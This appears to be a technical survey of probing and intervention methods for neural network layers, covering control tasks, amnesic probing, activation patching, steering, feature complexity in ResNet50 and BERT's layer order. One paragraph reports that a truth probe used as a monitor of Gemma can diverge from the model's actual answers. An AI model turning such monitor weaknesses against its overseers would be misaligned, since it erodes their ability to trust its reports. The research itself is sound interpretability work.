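| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Code length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% to 97.48%), while the two layers' code lengths remained clearly different.

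Selectivity is higher at layer 2 and code length is shorter at layer 1, but the two results are compatible. Control tags become harder to learn with depth because word identity becomes harder to read, and this alone raises selectivity. The real tags do not become easier to learn between layers 1 and 2. Code length more directly measures where parts of speech are easiest to read. Selectivity is more useful for finding out how far a probe could have relied on word identity.

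*Probing via Prompting* (2022) concludes that a control task's random labels do not guarantee that the probe alone is responsible for learning them. The paper tested a method that obtains the property from the model through a prompt. This method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. Selectivity would rank it as the worst probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other results.

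Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

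### Untrained networks as a baseline

A good score can also come from the architecture alone. When Alain and Bengio ran a sweep on a small convolutional network for MNIST before training, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% through the layers, even though all the weights were random. The largest improvement came at the first ReLU. Random nonlinear functions of the pixels give a linear probe more features to combine, as the two ReLUs did in the example with a single number.

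The remedy is to run the same sweep on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Voita and Titov did this with ELMo, keeping its trained embeddings and randomising everything above them. On a larger tagging dataset, accuracy was 91.3% on the embeddings, 95.7% on the first random layer and 97.8% on the first trained layer. About two thirds of the first trained layer's improvement over the embeddings therefore didn't require training that layer. A random layer still mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, and this context helps to distinguish nouns from verbs.

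The random version of ELMo had a code length of 294 kbit at both layers. In the trained version, the code length rose from 192 kbit at layer 1 to 216 kbit at layer 2. The difference between the trained layers must be due to training. But the MNIST result shows that probe results can also change with depth in an untrained network, so each architecture needs its own untrained baseline.

### Removing a property

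A probe that passes all these tests still shows only that a property is readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives two reasons why the network may not use the property. The probe may have found something that merely correlates with it, as word frequency correlates with part of speech, or later layers may not use what the probe reads. The second can easily happen in a transformer, because the residual stream carries earlier layers' contributions forward. To find out whether the network uses a property, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

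Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting the property. They train a linear probe and remove from every activation the part that lies along the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

where w has length 1. The probe's score w·h′ is now zero for every input. Another probe may still find the property along a different direction, so they repeat the procedure until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then the network continues from the reduced activation. Deleting many directions does damage in any case, so as a control they delete the same number of random directions.

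Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT. With the words visible in the input, BERT names the right word 94.1% of the time. A probe could read twelve coarse parts of speech with 92.3% accuracy, and to erase that information they had to remove 264 directions. BERT's accuracy then fell to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% when they removed 264 random directions. When they supplied the correct parts of speech as an extra input and retrained the output stage, accuracy recovered fully, so the drop came mainly from losing the part-of-speech information.

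Probes could also easily read where a phrase starts, with 85.1% accuracy against 59.3% for always guessing the most common label. Yet removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six linguistic properties, how well a probe could read a property did not correlate significantly with how much removing it reduced accuracy. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but phrase starts are a clear case of a property that is readable at one layer and unnecessary in later ones.

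The same method can compare layers, and it revealed two patterns that probing each layer would have missed. Elazar and colleagues removed a property at one layer, let the remaining layers run, and measured how much more this hurt performance than removing random directions. When BERT had to fill in a masked word, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. When the words were visible, probes could read parts of speech at every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removal did the most damage at layer 11, where it lowered performance by 41 points.

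If removal hurts much more than random deletion, later layers use something in the deleted directions. It may be the property or a close correlate, and a separate test, such as giving the correct labels back to the network, is needed to tell which. If removal does no harm, the network does not need the linearly readable form of the property from that layer on, though it may still use a nonlinear form or compute the property again. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers still read it almost as well, losing 6 to 13 points.

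### Transplanting an activation

Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting part of it. The researcher runs the network on a source input and a target input, copies the activation at one layer and one token from the source run into the target run,

h_target ← h_source

and lets the network finish. If the output moves towards the source's output, the transplanted activation influences it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probes at every layer of a 12-layer vision transformer, a transformer that processes patches of an image as tokens. They trained it to count up to ten black rectangles on a grid. It has an additional token, CLS, whose final vector produces the answer.

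In one experiment, Huang and Chang used a source image with two objects and a target image with only one of them, and transplanted the shared object's activation from the source to the target. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two. Since the object was the same in both images, its activation evidently carried information about the total. Yet a probe on object tokens read the total poorly in those layers. In the final layers, the probe exceeded 90% accuracy, but transplanting an object's activation no longer changed the answer. The order was reversed for the CLS token. Probes could read the total from it with over 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but transplanting it affected the answer only in the final layers.

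Attention probably moves the count from the object tokens to CLS over the middle layers. A transplant into CLS during those layers fails because later layers keep writing to it, and a transplant into an object token near the end fails because no later layer uses it. Huang and Chang call this account preliminary. The mismatch on object tokens may also be smaller than it looks, since the probe had to distinguish ten counts, while the transplant only had to distinguish one from two. With three or four objects, a transplant into the middle layers moved the answer toward the correct count, but often not all the way, which is consistent with these tokens holding only a rough total.

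Patching replaces everything that differs between the two activations, so a positive result shows only that some difference at that layer and token affects the output. Attributing the effect to a particular property requires inputs that differ in that property and little else. A negative result applies only to that layer and token, because the same information may reach the output through other tokens.

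### Whether the most readable layer is also the most influential

Several studies from 2026 have compared the two layer by layer in larger models. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) reports the widest gap. In its experiment, Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer language model, played both speakers in 28 dialogues about planning research. The speakers were high-school students, junior researchers, researchers or professors, and never stated their credentials. Just before the model's next turn, a probe could read the partner's level of expertise best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy (chance was 25%), but was near chance by layer 40. Transplanting the difference between two levels at layer 8 produced 1% of the full effect, compared with 86% at layer 36.

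Part of that contrast follows from how they measured it. They measured the change in a probe's output at the last layer, and a late transplant leaves few layers that could undo its effect. The probe was also for a property that had become nearly unreadable by layer 40. But the contrast also appears in the model's actual predictions. Late transplants changed about one in three of the five most probable next tokens, while transplants at layer 8 changed almost none. The result comes from one model and a small set of dialogues that the same model wrote.

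Other studies intervene by steering, which means adding a direction to the activation while the model generates text. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared probing and steering for emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. The layer with the best probe was at a relative depth of 0.29 in one model and at the very end in another, while the best layer for steering was always between 0.48 and 0.74. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the best probe was at the last of 28 layers, but adding a direction for joy there raised the probability of joy in the output by only 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Wang and colleagues report that steering in the middle was about 26 times as effective, but they compared steering four middle layers at once with steering the last layer alone. Steering a single middle layer raised the probability by 0.15, about seven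 times as much as steering the last layer, with a confidence interval that just included zero. Steering is also harder at the last layer because no later layers can act on the change.

Probe accuracy and the effect of intervening on a layer agree in some cases but not in others. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) ranked the layers of speech models by probe accuracy and by the benefit of steering there. For speaker gender in Whisper, the rankings were unrelated (correlation 0.004), and the best layer was 9 for probing and 23 for steering. For speaker age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 and 12. In Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that the probe was perfect at layer 5, where intervention also had its largest effect. But the probe was informative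 at every layer from 0 to 15, so probing could not have singled out layer 5.

An intervention can fail even when the model uses the property. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer, chosen because probes worked well there, had no effect on behaviour. Probes on later layers showed that the added signal disappeared within a few layers, which the paper attributes to the model repairing itself. When the researchers steered a range of layers, the signal lasted to the output. Because the results depend so much on the form of the intervention, it is hard to name one layer at which a model "uses" a property.

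Probes and interventions can disagree within a single layer too. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference, the line from the average activation of one class to that of the other. The best probe can point elsewhere because part of its direction may serve to cancel noise. Suppose one number in the activation is the property plus noise, and another is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, but steering along the probe's direction also changes the second number, which the property doesn't affect.

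Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation into features, then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high in both changed 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only in the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. On held-out data, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The probe's score changed by 24% when they removed the probe-only features and by 5% when they removed the shared ones. The score of a monitor built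 on this probe could therefore rise with little change in the model's answers, or barely move when the answers did change.

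## Image networks: simple and complex features compared

A layer sweep gives one curve for one property, such as the class of a photograph in Alain and Bengio's sweep of ResNet50. Comparing simple features with complex ones requires many such curves and a way to reduce each curve to a score. Fel and colleagues did this in 2024 for 10,000 features of a ResNet50. Researchers had already spent a decade comparing early and late layers by other methods, and their results mostly agree with the new scores.

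### A complexity score for one feature

The score builds on V-information, which *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced. V-information restricts the reader to predictors from a chosen family, V:

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

Here h is an activation and z is the strength of a feature. Both terms on the right are averages of −log p(z), where p(z) is the probability density that a predictor gives to the true value. The first term uses the best predictor in V without access to the activation, and the second uses the best one with access to it. If V contains every possible function, the difference between the terms is mutual information, which is the same from h to z as from z to h. In general, however, V-information can differ between the two directions, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points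 out.

Fel and colleagues chose linear probes that predict a number with a Gaussian error of fixed size. The formula then simplifies to

I_V = Var(z) × R²

where Var(z) is the feature's variance and R² is the share of that variance that the probe explains. For a feature scaled to a variance of 1, V-information is 0 if the probe does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it recovers the feature fully. The feature's complexity is

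K = 1 − (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) / n

where Iₗ is the V-information at layer l and n is the number of layers.

Suppose a colour feature has V-information of 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0 at the four layers of a network. The mean is about 0.94, so K is 0.06. A whisker feature with 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 has a mean of 0.35, so K is 0.65. A higher K means a more complex feature. Fel and colleagues write the reverse in one sentence, that a higher score marks a readily accessible feature, but complex features score near 1 in both their formula and appendix.

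Because K is an average, features with different curves can have the same K. A feature with values of 0, 0, 1 and 1 across four layers has a K of 0.5, and so does one with values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. K shows roughly how much of the network has to run, but choosing the layer for a probe still requires the curve.

### Ten thousand features from one ResNet50

Fel and colleagues trained the network on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training set, reaching 78.9% accuracy on the validation images. They took their features from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative weights, to find ten directions per class. When they replaced the activations with weighted sums of these directions, more than 99% of the network's predictions stayed the same.

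The researchers grouped 10,000 features, too many to inspect individually, into 150 clusters and examined 30 that covered the range of scores. Clusters for sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and, less predictably, watermarks had low scores. Trademarks, signs of low image resolution and various features of people scored in the middle. The network had these features of people even though ImageNet has no class for people. Ears and curves scored high, and whiskers and insect legs, thin filaments that image networks are known to trace badly, scored highest. Features of animals tended to score higher than others, perhaps because ImageNet requires fine distinctions between similar animals.

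The ranking largely matches what people would call simple and complex, although the score's definition does not guarantee this. Fel and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory, and it is based on their own reading of 30 clusters.

They also traced how the features reach the penultimate layer. Each block of a ResNet adds its output to its input, much as a transformer layer adds to the residual stream:

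hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + gₗ(hₗ)

They compared the final values of the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features with each term of this sum. They used centred kernel alignment, which is high when two sets of numbers arrange the same images in a similar way. For simple features, the first term already held nearly all the information after block 3, and later blocks passed it on with little change. For complex features, both terms became gradually more informative through the network. They repeated the comparison using V-information instead of kernel alignment, on another copy of ResNet50 with another set of features, and found the same overall trend.

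Every feature in the study comes from the penultimate layer, so the sample leaves out any simple feature that the network computes early and later discards. Other networks do seem to discard some simple features. *Prune and distill* (Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues, 2022) measured how much information single units in VGG-16, which has no residual connections, carry about the part of the image they cover. Information about brightness fell from the first layer onwards. Information about contrast declined after peaking at layer 3, and information about edges and corners declined after peaking at layer 5. Information about the image's class stayed low for half the network's depth and rose steeply in the last, fully connected layers.

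To test whether training causes the decline, Muratore and colleagues kept the trained weights up to a certain layer and used random weights in all later ones. Information about contrast then kept growing through the random convolutional layers, so training causes its decline in the trained network. Much of the decline for edges, however, also occurred with random weights. The researchers measured single units, so the study does not establish that simple features stop being linearly readable in VGG-16. A linear probe that combines all the units of a late layer might still read contrast well.

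### Complexity, training time and importance

Fel and colleagues saved the network after every epoch and tested how well a linear probe could read the fully trained network's 10,000 features from each earlier version's penultimate layer. They averaged the results over epochs, as K averages over layers, to score how late in training each feature became available. This score's correlation with K was close to 0.5, so features that need more layers tend to become available later in training, with many exceptions. Part of the correlation may be an artefact, because a feature that a linear probe cannot fully recover even from the fully trained penultimate layer would score high on both measures.

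They next asked how much each feature contributes to the network's decisions. The penultimate layer feeds the class scores through a single linear step, so this is easy to calculate:

importance = average of |(∂y/∂z) × z|

where y is the score of a class and ∂y/∂z is how much y changes per unit of the feature. After the first epoch, importance had no visible relation to complexity. After 90 epochs, the features with the most influence were mostly simple. The average complexity of all features rose quickly during training and then levelled off, but among the most important 1% it fell, which means that these features became readable at earlier layers as training went on. Fel and colleagues compare this to sediment settling.

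Two other results qualify the preference for simple features. Importance is an average over images, so a feature that occurs often, such as grass, scores higher than an equally influential one that occurs rarely. Complex features also matter collectively. When the researchers removed features, starting with the most complex, accuracy fell noticeably, although hardly any of the removed features was important by itself. Random noise in the image changed complex features more than simple ones, and masking some of the layer's neurons also damaged them more, because fewer neurons carried the same information.

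All of this depends on Fel and colleagues' stated assumption that each layer makes features as linearly readable as it can. Suppose that layer 3 has already computed everything needed to detect whiskers, but in a form that no linear probe can read until layer 6 converts it. K would count layers 3 to 5 as containing nothing about whiskers, and so overestimate the feature's complexity. Fel and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for a trained network, since a classifier has to make its classes linearly separable in the end, but they say that it clearly fails early in training. So when important features sink, the network may have found a shorter way to compute them, or it may compute them at the same layer as before but hold them in a more readable form.

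### General and specific layers, 2014

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) made the first careful layer-by-layer comparison of what early and late layers are good for. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of network A, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify B. If the result matched a network trained on B from the start, they counted the copied features as general, and if it was worse, as specific to A.

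Yosinski and colleagues ran a control to test whether copying and freezing layers reduces accuracy by itself. They froze layers copied from network B and trained new layers above them on B's original task. Accuracy stayed at the original 62.5% with one or two frozen layers but fell with three to six, most of all with four or five. The original layers had adjusted to each other during training in a way that the new layers could not recover. Without this control, the researchers would have attributed the whole loss to specific features.

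With the control taken into account, layers 1 and 2 transfer almost perfectly from A to B. The losses at layers 3 to 5 come mainly from separating layers that had adjusted to each other, and features being specific to A account for most of the loss only at layers 6 and 7. The loss also depends on how different the tasks are. In a second experiment, one half contained man-made things and the other natural ones, and accuracy at the last transferred layer dropped by 25%, compared with 8% for the random split.

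Generality and simplicity are different properties. A simple texture detector might be useful only for telling breeds of cat apart, while a more complex face detector might serve hundreds of tasks. In the first layers, however, features are both general and simple, since networks learn edge filters and blobs of colour there whatever the task. The experiment also shows that the last layers of a classifier are specialised as well as complex, so a property that the training task does not need may be easier to read from earlier layers.

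### Counting detectors, 2017 to 2020

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) looked for single units that detect named concepts. They collected images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each convolutional unit, they mapped the strongest 0.5% of its activations, enlarged the map to the size of the image, and divided its overlap with the marked regions by the combined area of the two. They counted a unit as a detector of a concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04, and if several concepts qualified, they labelled the unit with the best match.

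Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compared these automatic labels with human ones. Raters looked at the patches of image that activated each unit most and described what they had in common, and the study kept the units whose descriptions other raters accepted. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to recognise 205 kinds of scene, the human descriptions fell into these groups:

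| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part of an object | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Units with an accepted description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

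Colour units fall from 63% of the described units in layer 1 to 6% in layer 5, while object units rise from 4% to 59%. The shift is gradual, and layer 5 still has 35 units for colour and texture. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors at higher layers in VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet. The same ordering appears within the last few layers of a VGG-16 with 13 convolutional layers. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that its eleventh layer has units for 28 classes of object and its thirteenth has units for 51. The number of object parts peaked at 25 in the eleventh layer, compared with 22 in the thirteenth, and the number of colours was 8 in both.

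The automatic labels are less reliable in early layers. Raters accepted 71% of them at layer 5 of AlexNet but only 37% at layer 1. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes the same problem in another image network, where units that look like curve or boundary detectors were given the names of objects that such an early layer could hardly detect. Such errors inflate the object counts in early layers and make the trend look weaker than it is.

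Counting units has a larger limitation, because a layer can also represent concepts along directions that combine several units. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to layer 5, which mixes the units without losing any information, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Yet new upper layers trained on the rotated activations reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for those trained on the originals. Rotation likewise makes no difference to a linear probe. The fall in colour units from 36 to 12 is therefore consistent with Fel and colleagues' finding that colour stays readable throughout a network.

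The training task also affects what the late layers detect. Five convolutional layers are enough for object detectors to form, but they form only when they help with the task. Bau and colleagues tested versions of AlexNet that had learned without labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs. Their last convolutional layer had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network that had learned to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors. The scene classifiers developed object detectors although no training label named an object, presumably because a bed is good evidence of a bedroom.

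### From curves to cars

Counting the detectors in each layer does not show that the network builds late detectors from early ones. In *Zoom in*, Olah and colleagues (2020) investigated this by examining the weights between features. They proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that understandable circuits of weights connect them, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

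*Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's notes on the article, summarises three of its examples. Detectors of short curves excite a detector of a longer curve in the next layer if they bend the same way, and inhibit it if they bend the opposite way. Separate paths detect dogs' heads facing left and facing right, and a later layer combines them into a detector for heads in any pose. A car detector combines detectors of wheels, windows and car bodies. Later in the network, cars share units with other features instead of having their own. Someone counting detectors would record this as a loss, even if a linear probe could still find cars by combining the shared units.

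The curve circuit is the most closely tested. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out InceptionV1's curve-detection algorithm from its weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network that people can follow. Circuits like these are direct evidence that complex features come later because they are built from simpler ones, as theory suggests. But they are a few examples that researchers picked and analysed by hand, so they don't show how many of a network's features are built this cleanly.

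The methods also seem to disagree about curves. InceptionV1 has curve detectors in an early layer, but Fel and colleagues rank curves among the complex features. The two studies may have used the same name for different things. A feature of the penultimate layer could represent a large curved outline anywhere in the picture, while an early unit responds to a short arc in one place. A feature's name is therefore a poor guide to which layer a probe will find it in.

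### Counting the parts that act together

Another way to measure complexity is to ask how many parts of the input must be present together for a feature to have its effect. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, call this number the order of an interaction. They divide an image into patches, hide some by replacing them with an average value, and record the score v that the correct class receives. For two patches, the interaction is

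I(eye, nose) = v(both) − v(eye) − v(nose) + v(neither)

If the score for "dog" is 0 with neither patch, 1 with either one and 5 with both, the interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. The pair contributes 3 points beyond what the patches contribute separately, and its order is 2. For a larger set S, the formula adds and subtracts the scores of all its subsets:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

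Cheng and colleagues apply this to a middle layer by training a linear classifier on the layer's activations and using the classifier's score as v. Like K, the measure therefore depends on what a linear classifier can read from the layer.

The experiments covered several small image-classification networks and two versions of BERT. Classifiers on early layers used fewer high-order interactions than classifiers on later layers. Low-order interactions were stronger overall, and most of the low-order interactions that the network finally used were already present in its early and middle layers. Those layers also contained many interactions that the final output did not use, and the later layers mainly removed them. In ResNet-20, the last layers mostly dropped redundant high-order interactions and added nothing new. This fits the results for VGG networks, where complexity, as measured by redundancy,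 peaked in the middle layers. It also resembles the tunnel effect, in which the last layers of some networks add little to what a probe can read.

Order and K measure different things. Order is closer to span and depends on patch size. A whisker can fit into one patch, so a whisker feature might have an order of 1 despite its high K. The findings for the two measures agree where they can be compared. Low-order interactions and low-K features are both more stable when the image contains noise, and both dominate the output. Cheng and colleagues also found that networks trained separately on the same task share more of their low-order interactions than of their high-order ones.

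Complexity measured in this way need not increase smoothly. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, found that networks readily learn very simple and very complex interactions but usually fail to learn those in between. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same gap across several domains. Both papers define order differently, as the number of other parts visible while two parts interact, so their results do not directly contradict the finding that low orders dominated in Cheng and colleagues' networks. Both also describe a network's output rather than its separate layers, but they are a reason not to assume that every level of complexity appears at its own depth.

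### Vision transformers

Fel and colleagues studied one convolutional network and list vision transformers among the models that still need testing. Vision transformers also have residual connections, so simple features could travel through them in the same way. Fel and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues (2021), who suggest that the two kinds of network learn similar features, and Raghu and colleagues (2021), who found substantial differences between the layers of ResNets and vision transformers.

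A vision transformer has a separate activation for each token, so a complexity score has to specify the token as well as the layers. In Huang and Chang's counting transformer, the total became readable earlier at the CLS token than at the object tokens, so the same feature would have a lower K at the CLS token. The assumption behind K may not even hold for the object tokens, because they influenced the answer before a probe could read the total from them well.

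## BERT and the order of linguistic tasks

The classic evidence that language models encode simple features before complex ones is Tenney, Das and Pavlick's *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019). In the classical pipeline for natural language processing (NLP), a program that analyses text labels the individual words, then works out the grammar of the sentence, and handles questions of meaning last. BERT was not designed with these stages. It learned mainly by filling in masked words from the words on both sides. Tenney and colleagues nevertheless found that the results of these stages become readable in BERT's layers in roughly the traditional order. Later studies reproduced much of this but disputed what it means.

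### Eight tasks in one format

Tenney and colleagues used eight tasks, most of which apply to the sentence "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board":

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | "join" is a verb and "board" is a noun |
| Constituents | "the board" is a noun phrase and "will join the board" is a verb phrase |
| Dependencies | "Vinken" is the subject of "join" and "board" is its object |
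| Named entities | "Pierre Vinken" is a person |
| Semantic roles | Pierre Vinken does the joining, and the board is what he joins |
| Coreference | "he" in the next sentence refers to Pierre Vinken |
| Semantic proto-roles | Pierre Vinken joins deliberately |
| Relations | in "smoke from the fire", the fire is the cause of the smoke |

Semantic roles concern meaning, unlike dependencies, which concern grammar. "The window" is the subject of "the window broke" and the object of "she broke the window", but its semantic role is the same in both.

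All eight tasks use a format called edge probing, which *What do you learn from context?* (2019) introduced. The probe receives the activations of one or two marked spans of text and predicts a label. For coreference, it receives the activations for "he" and "Pierre Vinken" and decides whether they refer to the same person, so it does not have to find the two expressions itself. It has no access to the rest of the sentence, so any information it has about the other words must have reached the spans through BERT's attention layers. The probe is more powerful than a linear one because it learns how to combine the tokens within a span. The results therefore show what a small network can read from the activations, and the concern that motivated control tasks, that a probe may learn the task itself, applies here too.

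### Centre of gravity and expected layer

Both of Tenney and colleagues' measures rely on probes that read several layers at once. For each task, a probe receives a weighted sum of a token's activations at all layers from 0 (the embeddings) to L:

h = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

During training, the probe learns the scaling factor γ and the weights s, which are positive and add up to 1. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

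E_s = 0·s₀ + 1·s₁ + … + L·s_L

The centre of gravity is an average, so it can hide how the weights are distributed across layers. If layers 2 and 10 each have a weight of ½, the centre of gravity is 6, although layer 6 has a weight of zero. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) notes a related limitation of the weights. They give an idea of the order of tasks but do not directly measure how similarly two tasks use the layers.

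The expected layer comes from a series of probes. One reads only the embeddings, the next reads layers 0 and 1, the next layers 0 to 2, and so on. The gain from layer l is the improvement over the previous probe,

Δₗ = Score(layers 0 to l) − Score(layers 0 to l − 1)

and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

E_Δ = (1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + … + L·Δ_L) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L)

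Suppose a model has four layers and the probes score 50, 70, 80, 85 and 90. The gains are 20, 10, 5 and 5, which add up to 40, so the expected layer is (20 + 20 + 15 + 20) / 40 ≈ 1.9.

The calculation excludes the 50 points that come from the embeddings. This matters for parts of speech, because a probe on the embeddings alone gets about 89% of the tags right. The expected layer for this task mainly describes where BERT resolves the remaining words, such as "run", whose part of speech depends on context.

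### The order, and two sentences that test it

Tenney and colleagues found that parts of speech come first in BERT's layers, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The abstract of their paper, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, lists named entities after grammatical parsing, but their expected layer is low because many names need little context.

Information for the grammatical tasks was concentrated in a few layers, while information for the semantic tasks was spread over much of the network. For relations and proto-roles, the weights were almost even across layers, so assigning either task to one layer would be misleading.

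The order is an average over thousands of examples, and a single sentence need not follow it. Tenney and colleagues traced the probes' predictions for "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" means "beat easily". By layer 2 or 3, the probes had identified Toronto's semantic role as the one that was smoked. They first labelled Toronto as a place, and changed the label to an organisation, the team, only in layers 3 to 7. On average, semantic roles are resolved after entity types, but here the role was resolved first.

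In a second sentence, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes' labels changed in pipeline order as BERT apparently came to represent "china today" as the name of a broadcaster. The tag for "today" changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity type changed from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. The probes labelled the organisation as the one doing the blacking out only in layers 6 to 9.

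These are two chosen examples, and they show only the order of the probes' predictions. Finding out whether the role of "toronto" caused the change in its entity type would require an intervention. The average order also doesn't show when BERT uses each property. Elazar and colleagues' removal experiments test that more directly.

### How far apart the words are

In the example sentence, "Vinken" and "join" are a few words apart, but a pronoun may be several sentences away from the name it refers to. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, argued that such differences in distance could produce much of the order that Tenney and colleagues found. They defined context length as the minimum number of tokens needed for a prediction, and measured it from the start of the first span to the end of the last. They then recalculated the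 expected layers of seven tasks in the 12-layer version of BERT, leaving out parts of speech because that task concerns single words, so the distance doesn't vary.

Slobodkin and colleagues confirmed Tenney and colleagues' experimental findings. But when they included examples with longer contexts, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations. They then grouped the examples by context length, such as 3 to 5 tokens, and found that dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every group. Yet if all the dependencies in a dataset span at least 9 tokens and all the entities span 3 to 5, dependencies appear to come later than entities.

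This reversal is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose that dependencies have an expected layer of 2 in short contexts and 5 in long ones, and that entities have 3 and 6. Dependencies come earlier in both cases. Now suppose that 90% of the dependencies are long and 90% of the entities are short. The averages are

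dependencies: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7
entities: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3

and entities appear to come earlier. (In the real measure, each group's weight also depends on how much its score improves over the layers.) Slobodkin and colleagues found the same kind of reversal for semantic roles and constituents. Semantic roles have the higher expected layer in every range of lengths, but appear to come earlier if all of them are short and all the constituents are long.

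One remedy is to impose the same lengths on both tasks:

difference = Σ [E(task 2, c) − E(task 1, c)] × P(c | task 1)

where the sum runs over the ranges of length c, E is the expected layer within a range, and P is the share of task 1's examples in that range. With the invented numbers, entities come exactly one layer after dependencies, whichever task supplies the lengths. In the real data, this correction made the difference between one pair of tasks more than 50 times larger, a change of 1.24 layers, and reduced another by 86%, or 0.73 of a layer. Some pairs changed order.

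Slobodkin and colleagues also calculated how far each task's expected layer could move if its examples had any mix of lengths. Choosing the mix separately for each task allows 196 rankings of the seven tasks. One of them is constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, relations, entities, coreference, proto-roles. So a ranking from a single dataset may reflect the dataset as much as BERT. But seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and about 96% of those rankings can't occur with any mix of lengths. Many of the 196 also require mixes that no ordinary text would have.

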